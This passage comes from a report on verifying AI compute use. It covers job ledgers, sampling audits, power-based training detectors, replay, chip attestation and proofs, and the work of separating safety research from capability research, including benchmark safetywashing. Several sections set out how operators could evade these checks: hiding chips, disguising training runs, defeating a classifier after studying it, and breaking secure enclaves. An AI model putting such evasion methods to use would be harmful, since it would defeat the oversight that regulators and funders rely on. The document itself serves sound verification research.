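Whether a gap of 4.7% matters depends on the claim. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want data centres to keep a registry of what their chips do and then show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations. At 4.8 × 10²² operations a month, the hidden use would take about 17 years to reach the limit, so the gap would be harmless unless some 200 clusters had the same gap and pooled it. But if the operator had promised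 that *all* its capacity would go to safety, the same gap would leave room for a sizeable secret project. Most research on compute accounting concerns treaties. Baker and colleagues, for example, focus on the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a job ledger would often have to meet a stricter standard than these methods aim for.

### Who supplies the figures

The sum is weak evidence if the operator supplies every number in it. An operator could hide almost all of the 33,600 chip-hours by reporting 954 chips instead of 1,000, or hide all of them by adding them to idle time. Either way, the totals would still add up, and the hash tree would preserve the false figures.

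The total therefore has to come from someone else, such as a supplier that knows how many chips it sold or an inspector who has counted them. When a customer rents its chips, the bill is a useful check because the provider doesn't want to bill for too few hours and the customer doesn't want to pay for too many. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that cloud providers add up each customer's jobs and compare the sum with the hours on the bill. A company that owns its chips has no such bill to compare against.

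Checking idle time also requires outside evidence, which could come from electricity meters. Suppose a busy chip draws four times as much power as an idle one. If 33,600 supposedly idle chip-hours were really busy, the cluster's chips would use about 4% more electricity than expected from the ledger. An auditor could detect that only by predicting the electricity use of all the honestly reported jobs to within a few percent, and jobs vary considerably in how much power they need.

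A user can also hide work inside a recorded job. Job 48213 reserved 64 chips for 48 hours, but the user might have finished the declared tests in 24 hours and spent the rest on something else. All 3,072 chip-hours would still appear in the ledger, so counting them wouldn't reveal the undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to tackle this, all of which rely on sensors outside the chips. In the first, the verifier works out how many operations the declared job really required and how many chip-hours an efficient user would have needed for them:

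chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The estimate then depends on the assumed utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50%, a level that large training runs commonly reach, but the jobs on the example cluster achieved only 40%, the verifier would credit the operator with 480,000 of its 600,000 recorded chip-hours. The other 120,000 would look unexplained even if the operator had reported every job honestly. If instead the verifier assumed 40% and the operator secretly achieved 50%, the operator could finish all the declared work in 480,000 chip-hours and use the other 120,000 for anything else. A ten-point error in either direction therefore puts the estimate off by 120,000 chip-hours, more than three times the gap the verifier is trying to explain.

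The second approach estimates the number of operations from power draw and similar measurements. But chips often repeat calculations because that can be faster than fetching the stored results, so the verifier has to decide how much repetition to allow. The third approach compares each job's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern expected for the declared kind of work. A cheat might defeat it by completing the declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its normal pattern, and Baker and colleagues recommend research on whether such imitation is feasible.

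They think governments could eventually verify large-scale compute use with confidence. But their report is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, and they expect hardware-based methods to remain open to evasion until substantial research has been done. For a ledger in the near future, a chip count and an honest figure for idle time are probably more attainable than precise estimates of operations.

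### Proving that something did not happen

Compute accounting covers only the chips the auditor knows about. If the operator rents 47 chips from another company and runs a secret project there, the sum for the declared pool will still balance exactly, and every figure in it will be correct.

Baker and colleagues treat hiding jobs on known chips and hiding the chips themselves as separate problems, and a cheat needs to do only one of them. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of detecting hidden jobs but only a 30% chance of detecting hidden chips. A sensible cheat would hide chips, so the verifier's chance of catching the cheat is about 30%. Better accounting of the declared chips wouldn't improve that chance.

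Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that it is usually much easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. A company can give a credible account of what one research team did, but would struggle to prove that it has no other team. They see some hope because compute is finite, so the more of it an operator can account for, the less remains for anything else. Secret chip production would make this accounting unreliable, though they add that money and skilled staff are also limited, so a country that invests heavily in known chips has less to spend on secret ones.

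Petrie and colleagues would apply the same reasoning with their security processors. Each processor would issue receipts for the work its chip did and confirm when the chip was idle or switched off. If the receipts added up to the full capacity of a data centre, the operator could prove, for example, that none of its chips had worked on a training run above a certain size, without revealing what they had done instead. The proof would cover only chips fitted with the processors, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that making the processors secure would require solving several technical problems. One is that a cheat might pass off work done elsewhere as ordinary training data.

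*Training Witnesses* addresses a narrower negative claim, that a developer did *not* use particular data in training. Most earlier systems could establish only that the developer did use it. Proof that data was not used could help a funder that had banned specific datasets, but a funder can't list in advance everything that would count as capability work.

These difficulties matter more for some promises in a job ledger than for others. A company that promises a tenth of its chips to safety work needs a trustworthy figure for total capacity, but it doesn't have to explain every job outside that share. Its auditor would mainly have to confirm that the safety entries were true and that no job appeared twice. A company that promises to do no capability work has a harder task, because even one unexplained block of time could include some.

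### How many entries to check

Nobody can investigate every job on a busy cluster, so auditors would check a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the entries is false. A randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent choices are all true with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 100 of the ledger's 10,000 entries are false, *f* is 1%, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false entry. The size of the ledger hardly matters. If 1% of a million entries were false, 300 checks would do about as well.

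The method is much weaker when lies are rare. If only one entry in a ledger of 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. An auditor would have to check 9,500 entries to have a 95% chance. One false entry could be enough for a cheat, because a single job might use a large part of the cluster.

The remedy is to weight the sample by size. The auditor numbers all 600,000 recorded chip-hours, picks a number at random and checks the job that chip-hour belongs to. A job that used 20% of the recorded chip-hours then has a 20% chance of selection on each draw, and the chance of selecting it at least once in 14 draws is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. Small jobs are less likely to be checked. Job 48213, with 3,072 chip-hours, would have only a 7% chance of selection in those 14 draws, but a small false entry also does less damage to a claim about shares of capacity.

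Splitting a large job into pieces doesn't help a cheat avoid a sample weighted by chip-hours, because the pieces add up to the same number of chip-hours. Splitting can make even an unweighted sample more effective. Harack and colleagues argue that random tests would be enough to catch a developer that divides a forbidden training run into a thousand small jobs. If those thousand were among 10,000 jobs in total, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

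As in Lin and Zhang's market, the record has to be fixed before anyone draws the sample, so the operator must publish the root of the hash tree first.

If an auditor checks 300 weighted draws and finds nothing false, they can say with 95% confidence that false entries cover no more than about 1% of recorded chip-hours, or 6,000 chip-hours in the example. With only 14 clean draws, that limit would rise to about 19%.

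Sampling from the ledger can't uncover jobs that aren't in it. An auditor with independent sensors could instead pick chips and moments at random and check whether a ledger entry accounts for what each chip was doing. In the example, no entry accounts for 4.7% of all chip-hours, so 63 spot checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one unexplained use. These checks would still miss jobs run on chips outside the declared pool.

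All these figures assume that a check always recognises a false entry. When 1% of entries are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, but this falls to 78% if the checks recognise only half of the false entries they examine. Checking more entries does not help catch someone who can fool the check every time.

Wrongly flagging true entries is as troublesome as missing false ones. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of true entries. In a ledger with no false entries, 300 checks would then produce about three flags on average, and at least one with 95% probability. If 1% of the entries were false, 300 perfect checks would also produce at least one flag with 95% probability, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from a single flag.

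## What experiments show about checking a recorded job

The ledger lists job 48213 as two days of attacking a model with adversarial prompts, but the user might have spent the time training a model to write code. An auditor could check by measuring the chips while they work, rerunning part of the job, getting a signed statement from the chips about their software, or demanding a mathematical proof of what was computed. Researchers have tried all four methods, but much of the evidence comes from single chips, small models or simulations.

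The two accounts of job 48213 describe physically different computations. A test of refusals is inference, in which the model reads a prompt and computes an answer in a series of forward passes through its weights. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, and then an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

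### Recognising a job from measurements

A classifier is a program that learns to sort examples into types. To build one for computing jobs, researchers run jobs of known types and record measurements such as power draw and memory use. They train the program to find patterns in these recordings, then test it on different recordings.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used data from 3,430 jobs on an MIT research cluster to test whether classifiers could identify which of 26 neural network designs a job used. The classifiers were given one minute of readings from each GPU's seven sensors. The best classifier was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. The same method was right 82% of the time with the first minute, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

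Tang and colleagues ran and labelled the jobs themselves, so nobody had a reason to disguise one. The result suggests that an auditor could check an entry's claim about the type of model. But all the jobs were training jobs, so it doesn't show that the auditor could tell training from a test of refusals.

Rahman and Tajdari studied that second problem. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. This doesn't measurably slow a job down, whereas one detailed profiling tool makes jobs take between 13 and 54 times as long. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to large data-centre chips.

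In one experiment, a classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second recordings as training or not training. It mislabelled about 3.1% of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, if an auditor took one recording from each of 1,000 honest evaluation jobs, about 31 of the jobs would look like secret training runs.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds, each time inventing new ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier on the results. After learning from examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. When they left a disguise out of its training, it still caught 95% on average, as long as the evader hadn't studied the classifier. In the last round, the evader could examine the previous round's classifier in detail, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%.

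Rahman and Tajdari treat that last round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. For a public ledger, access to the classifier might be normal, because both people checking an auditor's verdicts and people trying to fool the classifier will want to see it. Rahman and Tajdari have released theirs and invited others to try to defeat it.

The readings also come from the chip, through software that the machine's operator controls. This is acceptable on a pool like CAIS's if the suspect is a user, because users control their own programs but not the operator's monitoring. It is a serious problem if a company keeps a ledger of its own work, because the company could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results for that case assume special hardware that protects the readings, signs them and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software.

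Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a recent data-centre GPU, instead of using the chip's own readings. The auditor would own the probe, so the operator couldn't alter its readings with software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. The update at the end of a training step was especially easy to recognise.

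Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, the classifier learned only from the other three. It caught training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% of the time for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule aimed at the update raised detection for the fourth to at least 98%.

Disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%. A user with 3,072 chip-hours of training to hide would need between about 4,300 and 10,000 chip-hours to finish it. This makes classification more useful when combined with a ledger, since the extra chip-hours have to appear in some entry or show up as unexplained use.

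### Comparing a job with its declaration

An auditor with a ledger can check whether a chip is doing what its entry says, which is a narrower task than training a classifier to recognize forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power measurements alone could identify a job when a government was trying to hide it, but thought the task might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The inspectors could then record what the declared work looks like on the operator's own chips.

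Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one H200. He recorded 23.4 hours of data with a current probe and fitted the detector only to examples of permitted work, which was inference and idle time. The detector flagged anything unlike those examples. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

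Kimpson also ran the detector continuously for a day. He hid 188 episodes of training among the inference, each lasting between about five seconds and four minutes. The detector caught them all, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

However, the chip ran inference for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. Half an hour without a false alarm is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. The detector would monitor job 48213 for 3,072 chip-hours, so at that rate it could raise more than 19,000 alarms even if the job was honest. The true rate may be far lower, but it would have to be thousands of times lower for inspectors to follow up every alarm.

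The detector also depends on the quality of its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on almost the whole time the chip was idle. That failure was obvious, but other faults in the reference caused the detector to miss all 188 training episodes while raising no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later run some known training to confirm that the alarm still works. The recordings should also cover several days, because when he made references from a few minutes of inference on one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

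An alarm from this detector means that the work differs from the declaration, and many things besides secret training can cause that. Ordinary scientific computing kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. So did a form of training that discarded every update and left the model unchanged. This could cause trouble for honest safety researchers, because some programs that search for adversarial prompts use backward passes, as training does. If job 48213 used such a program, its power draw might look like that of training even though the model's weights never changed.

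This method probably suits a company that serves the same few models all day better than it suits a research cluster, because the reference must include every kind of permitted work and researchers keep inventing new experiments. Kimpson used one model with 168 million weights and didn't test how the effort grows with the number of declared jobs. He also didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. In an informal demonstration in 2026, someone made the power draw of a real training run follow a curve chosen in advance.

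A single meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down.

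In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an inspector who checked each one separately would get about three false alarms a day. They therefore also combined the windows into a daily verdict. The best disguise they found hid training in 73% of individual windows, but the daily verdict still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, training with this disguise also took 93% more compute to reach the same result.

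All the power data in these tests came from a simulation, though, and the main job in the simulated data centre usually took up nine-tenths of the AI computing. The detector still worked when that share fell to a fifth. Job 48213 would use 64 of 1,000 chips, or 6.4%, well below any share Kimpson and colleagues tested. A power meter at the building's entrance could help to check a promise that a company's largest training run has stopped, but it is unlikely to help check individual entries on a cluster where dozens of small jobs run side by side.

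### Running part of a job again

Instead of inferring what a job did from its power draw, an auditor could run it again and compare the results. For training, the basic procedure has four steps:

1. The operator saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and publishes a hash of each one.
2. After the job has finished, the auditor picks a random stretch between two checkpoints.
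3. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, the auditor repeats the training with the recorded data and settings.
4. The auditor compares the result with the later checkpoint.

In 2021, researchers proposed a version of this called proof-of-learning, mainly so that developers could prove they had trained a model. Yonadav Shavit adapted the approach to arms control in 2023, with chips that would save traces of their work for inspectors. Other researchers have since found ways to forge early kinds of training record. Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem testing for code and data designed to fool a partial replay.

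A replay can be hard to judge because AI chips often get different answers when they repeat the same calculation. They round every result to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A GPU performs thousands of additions at once, and their order can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests the GPU is handling.

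One way to deal with this is to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that checks both inference and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. While the job runs, it records the values that pass from one block to the next and sends their hashes to the client. If the client later asks for a check, a secure enclave (a protected area inside a processor) repeats the calculations for a few blocks and compares the results with the recorded values, allowing for rounding. Since the enclave handles only small pieces, the main job can run at full speed outside it. But any tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding also leaves some room for dishonest changes.

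The alternative is to make the replay match exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inference on Nvidia hardware can be repeated bit for bit without slower settings, as long as the software avoids certain operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The operator has to record details such as the exact type of chip and how many requests the chip processed together. The sample entry for job 48213 contains neither, so the ledger would need extra fields for these details, or at least a hash of a file containing them, to support this kind of replay.

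The check can require little computing. The auditor compares a hash of one set of values from deep inside the model, and those values depend on all the calculations before them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, could check enough samples to give strong statistical assurance however much inference the operator does. The estimate applies to an operator that misreports a percentage of its work. A single false entry in a large ledger would be harder to find, because a random sample may not include it.

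Operators can also choose software that always adds numbers in the same order, though it can run more slowly. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reportedly puts the slowdown at about 5%, which would add about 154 chip-hours to job 48213. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports a minimal slowdown. Both companies are said to use such software for training as well. Both slowdown estimates come from the companies themselves, and other companies' systems might slow down more.

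A rough calculation suggests that replay is practical for a ledger. Suppose an auditor has computers equal to 1% of the example cluster, which gives 7,200 chip-hours a month, and that repeating work takes ten times as many chip-hours as doing it the first time. The auditor can then repeat 720 chip-hours of work. That is less than a quarter of job 48213, but it is enough for 720 random samples of one chip-hour each over the month, more than twice the 300 checks in the earlier sampling example.

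Finding a place to run the replay is harder. The auditor needs the model, the code and the data, which may be a company's most valuable secrets. If the auditor owns the computers, the company has to trust the auditor not to leak anything, and if the company owns them, the auditor can't be sure which program they are running. Scher and Thiergart say a data centre that both sides trust would be hard to achieve.

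The operator could also supply false inputs for the replay. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the cluster's boundary that hashes all traffic in and out. The auditor could then check the replay data against those hashes. The device doesn't prevent secret jobs inside the cluster, but it makes their results harder to get out. Network taps between the machines could record some of the computation.

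A successful replay shows that the recorded program turns the recorded inputs into the recorded results, but not that the chips did nothing else in the same 48 hours. Someone still has to read the program to find out what it does. For job 48213, a successful replay would still be strong evidence that the user ran the refusal tests, because a user who had spent the two days training a coding model would have no refusal tests to repeat unless they had run those as well.

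### Signed statements from the chip

Attestation is meant to establish which program ran without rerunning it. The maker puts a secret key inside each chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. An auditor sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old answer. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's records and compares the hash with the approved software's hash.

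For job 48213, the signed statement could show that the script with the fingerprint 9f3c…a1 was running inside a protected part of the machine. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, describes how outsiders could also confirm that a particular model produced a particular output. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this could show that the model tested in an evaluation is the one customers use. Without such a check, a company could enter a refusal test in the ledger but run it on a different, better-behaved model. Both sides could also approve the test code in advance without seeing each other's secrets.

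Products in 2026 offer only part of this. *Beyond Training* found that Google and Amazon offer protected machines but don't extend the protection to their ready-made model services. OpenAI and Anthropic don't document any protection of this kind for inference. Even so, the paper rates the method as near-term, because the equipment already works and companies could adapt it within two or three years if a regulator required it.

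Most experiments on attestation have been attempts to break it, so there is no detection rate to compare with those for classifiers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Researchers have repeatedly broken the secure enclaves in ordinary processors and have also broken Nvidia's protected mode at low cost. Nvidia says its protection is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. A company that keeps its chips in its own building is in the best position to carry out such attacks.

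Readers of an attested ledger also have to trust the chip's maker. If the maker gave an operator a secret key, the operator could sign anything. Readers in one country may not accept that risk when the maker is based in another. An independent funder checking on academic researchers faces less risk, because few research groups have either the maker's cooperation or the equipment for a physical attack.

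Even sound attestation doesn't provide all the information a ledger needs. Monfared and colleagues point out that attestation tools check where a program came from and whether it is isolated from others, but don't show how anyone uses the chip. The H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has no sealed log of its activity, and whoever controls its host machine can reset or forge the GPU's counters.

Monfared and colleagues tested a way to learn something about a chip without trusting it or its operator. The auditor sends the chip a fresh puzzle and times the answer, which should arrive late if the chip is busy with something else. Some puzzles require a search that many parts of the chip can share, while others require a long chain of steps or the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Another test uses response times to check whether data is in the chip's own memory.

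Timed puzzles could help check idle time, which is one of the least reliable figures in compute accounting. If the operator reports 100 chips as idle, an auditor could send them puzzles at random moments and time the answers. But solving the puzzles uses power and occupies the chips. Monfared and colleagues present the timings as rough indicators, not proof, and an auditor can't tell from a late answer what else the chip was doing.

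### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof could settle the disagreement over who owns the replay computers. The operator first commits to the model's weights by publishing a hash of them. The auditor then picks a token from the job's output. The operator rewrites the calculation behind that token as a large set of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the operator's hardware.

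The main obstacle is the work of producing the proof. In a small test in 2026, proving where one token came from took over a million times as long as computing the token. The models and inputs were tiny, and the proofs hid the weights but not the model's design. Replacing the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic made the proofs about ten times faster to produce. However, the simplified model sometimes gives a different answer from the real one, which leaves an operator some room to change the output.

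The researcher argued that random sampling makes proofs practical even with a millionfold slowdown. A data centre that uses 0.1% of its computing for proofs can prove about one token in a billion. If the auditor picks the tokens at random afterwards, the operator can expect to produce roughly a billion false tokens before a check finds one. That is a few gigabytes of text, which isn't much for a data centre that serves millions of customers.

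Specialists in these proofs objected that a token depends on all the text before it, so the proof has to cover that text too. With 10,000 tokens of earlier text, the compute needed could rise by another factor of 10,000, and the same compute budget would prove only one token in ten trillion. Better methods are reportedly on the way. Proof systems have also contained mistakes that let someone prove a false statement undetected, so auditors would need to check the proof software too.

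The sampling argument works much less well for a research ledger, even if the specialists are too pessimistic. The 100,000 test conversations from job 48213 total about 125 million tokens, so the whole job is much smaller than the billion false tokens that sampling could leave undetected. An auditor could request 300 proofs from this job alone. At a slowdown of a million, those proofs would take as much computation as 300 million tokens, or 2.4 times the original job. If the specialists are right, a single proof for the last token of a conversation would have to cover all of its roughly 1,250 tokens and would take ten times as much computation as the job.

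*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a mathematical check with lower overhead, based on commitments to the large arrays of numbers that a model processes. It reports overhead of about 0.1% for the person checking and under 1% for the operator. At that level, every run could leave a record that others can verify. The operator could also prove that certain data went into a run without publishing the data. The figures come from the scheme's own designers. The scheme covers inference, so it would suit job 48213 better than a training run.

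Replaying random samples would probably be the best choice for a ledger that started soon, because it gives direct evidence about what a job computed and takes modest resources. Power measurements could help to choose which jobs to replay.

### Evidence about purpose

Even if job 48213 passes all these checks, a reader can't tell whether the results were for a safety team or a product team.

Nor can an auditor treat training as a sign of capability work. Both kinds of work involve both kinds of computation:

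| | Safety work | Capability work |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests | Teaching a model to write better programs |
| Inference | Testing whether adversarial prompts get past its refusals | Producing worked solutions to train the next coding model |

The classifiers in these experiments can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that treaty inspectors might verify that a model passed a required test, but someone else has to work out whether passing it makes the model any safer.

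Replay and attestation can still help a reviewer judge a job's purpose. They establish which code and data the job actually used, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on a job name like "refusal-test-3".

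## What studies show about telling safety work from capability work

A reviewer who has a job's code and data may still be unable to assign the job a single purpose. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which developers take a model that already writes fluent text and train it further on people's opinions of its answers.

### One run, two labels

Suppose job 48502 on the example cluster is a run of this kind. It reserves 128 chips for 48 hours, or 6,144 chip-hours. Before it starts, the model writes two answers to each of 50,000 prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair. About 10,000 of the prompts ask for something dangerous, such as a recipe for poison, and people usually prefer a refusal. The other 40,000 are ordinary requests for code, facts or advice, and people usually prefer the more correct and useful answer. The job then has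 two stages:

1. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.
2. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

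The score doesn't record why people liked an answer. A refusal to help a poisoner and a piece of working code might both score 3, and the training software processes both the same way. The job produces a single model that refuses more dangerous requests and also writes better code.

A safety team could run this job to make the model less harmful, and a product team could run it to please customers. Both would use the same script, data and chips, so the machine-recorded quantities in their entries would match, except for the times and the account. The declared name, project and purpose would also differ. A replay would confirm either entry.

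An auditor could not cleanly separate safety work from capability work by dividing up the job's data, because many single comparisons serve both. When people prefer a medical answer that admits uncertainty, for example, they make the model both safer and more useful. Dividing the job by prompt type would count a fifth of the chip-hours, about 1,229, as safety work, because a fifth of the prompts are dangerous requests.

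### Three tests of purpose

People who call something "safety work" may be referring to the researchers' intention, to the method they used, or to the effect on later models. The three tests can give different verdicts on the same job:

| Test | Question | Verdict on job 48502 | What a ledger could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | What did the researchers want to achieve? | Depends on the team | A declaration, dated before the run |
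| Method | What kind of work did they do? | Training on human feedback, which both kinds of team use | Fingerprints of the code, data and settings |
| Effect | Did later models become safer, more capable, or both? | Probably both | Nothing at the time, though the operator could add test results later |

Nobody can verify an intention from a computing record, but a dated declaration is still useful because later conduct can contradict it. If a team declares a safety experiment and the resulting weights appear in a product a month later, readers have something specific to ask about. People in a company may also have different intentions. A researcher might want a less harmful model, while the manager who approves the chips wants a more popular one.

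The method test is the easiest of the three to check because replay and attestation can support it. The effect test, which covers spillover, probably matters most to anyone worried about dangerous AI. A team can intend to do safety work, use an accepted safety method and still produce a large gain in capability. Measuring that gain requires an estimate of what later models would have been like without the job. The gain may also appear years later at another company that read about the method.

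### What safety benchmarks measure

Most evidence on the overlap comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark that measures safety separately from capability could help with the effect test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks do this. Researchers at CAIS, whose cluster rules also try to separate safety from capability, led the study.

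Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a general capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

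| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
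| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user wants | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the closest to job 48502, because they measure the kind of preferences the run trains on. A company could raise its score on either by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The negative figure for sycophancy means that more capable models flattered their users more, so a project that reduced flattery would at least work against the usual trend.

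The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject when telling safety work from capability work. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration, meaning how well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy. One measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the other had a correlation of 0.20. A team could therefore make the same project look like safety work or capability work by choosing between two respectable measures.

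These correlations compare different models, so they don't show what a particular run does to a particular model, which is what the effect test requires. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, but newer studies have found much the same confusion.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Its main analysis uses 48 of the benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, though for some the relation was negative. The pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024.

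BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows how this can happen. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that misreads the text. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias result for new commercial models.

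Refusal was an exception, because neither refusing dangerous requests nor refusing harmless ones was simply a matter of capability. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same trade-off in 134 models. It reduced eight safety benchmarks to three separate abilities, one of which ranged from strict refusal to tolerance of harmless requests. Scores on TruthfulQA were almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused. A single "safety score" would therefore mix abilities that can vary independently.

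Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, are less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks with up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, beating five of the 21 real models. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge in the first nine models tested, but this fell to 0.16 when the sample grew to 20 models.

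Wang and colleagues also point out that AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. A less capable model can therefore appear safer than a more capable one that is equally likely to attempt the harmful tasks.

Suppose the team behind job 48502 tests its model before and after the run. Refusals of dangerous requests rise from 70% to 90%, and success on programming tasks rises from 40% to 46%. The team can reasonably report both gains, but there is no common scale for comparing 20 points of refusal with 6 points of programming. Even with good measurements, someone has to decide how much a safety job is allowed to improve capabilities.

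### Labelling research from outside

Outsiders could also sort work by reading descriptions of it instead of measuring its effects. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this for 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so titles at 49% and 51% were classified differently.

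The estimated safety share rose over time at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. But the 90% confidence intervals of the three companies overlapped or nearly did, and the author warned that the fall at Anthropic might only mean that its product teams had begun to publish more. Readers also objected that Anthropic publishes many safety results on a separate site that the study had missed, and that companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models. If most capability work is secret, the safety share of published work is weak evidence of the safety share of all work.

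A complete job ledger would remove some of these problems by including unpublished work and weighting each job by chip-hours, rather than counting a short blog post and a year-long project equally. Its titles would be no more informative, though, so a classifier given only "Fine-tuning on human feedback" would have to guess whether the job was safety or capability work.

A classifier should do better with more text. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a forum report, used a language model to rate how far the results of 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 depended on the most capable AI of their time. The model received the text of each one and a written scoring guide, which the author had calibrated against hand-assigned labels.

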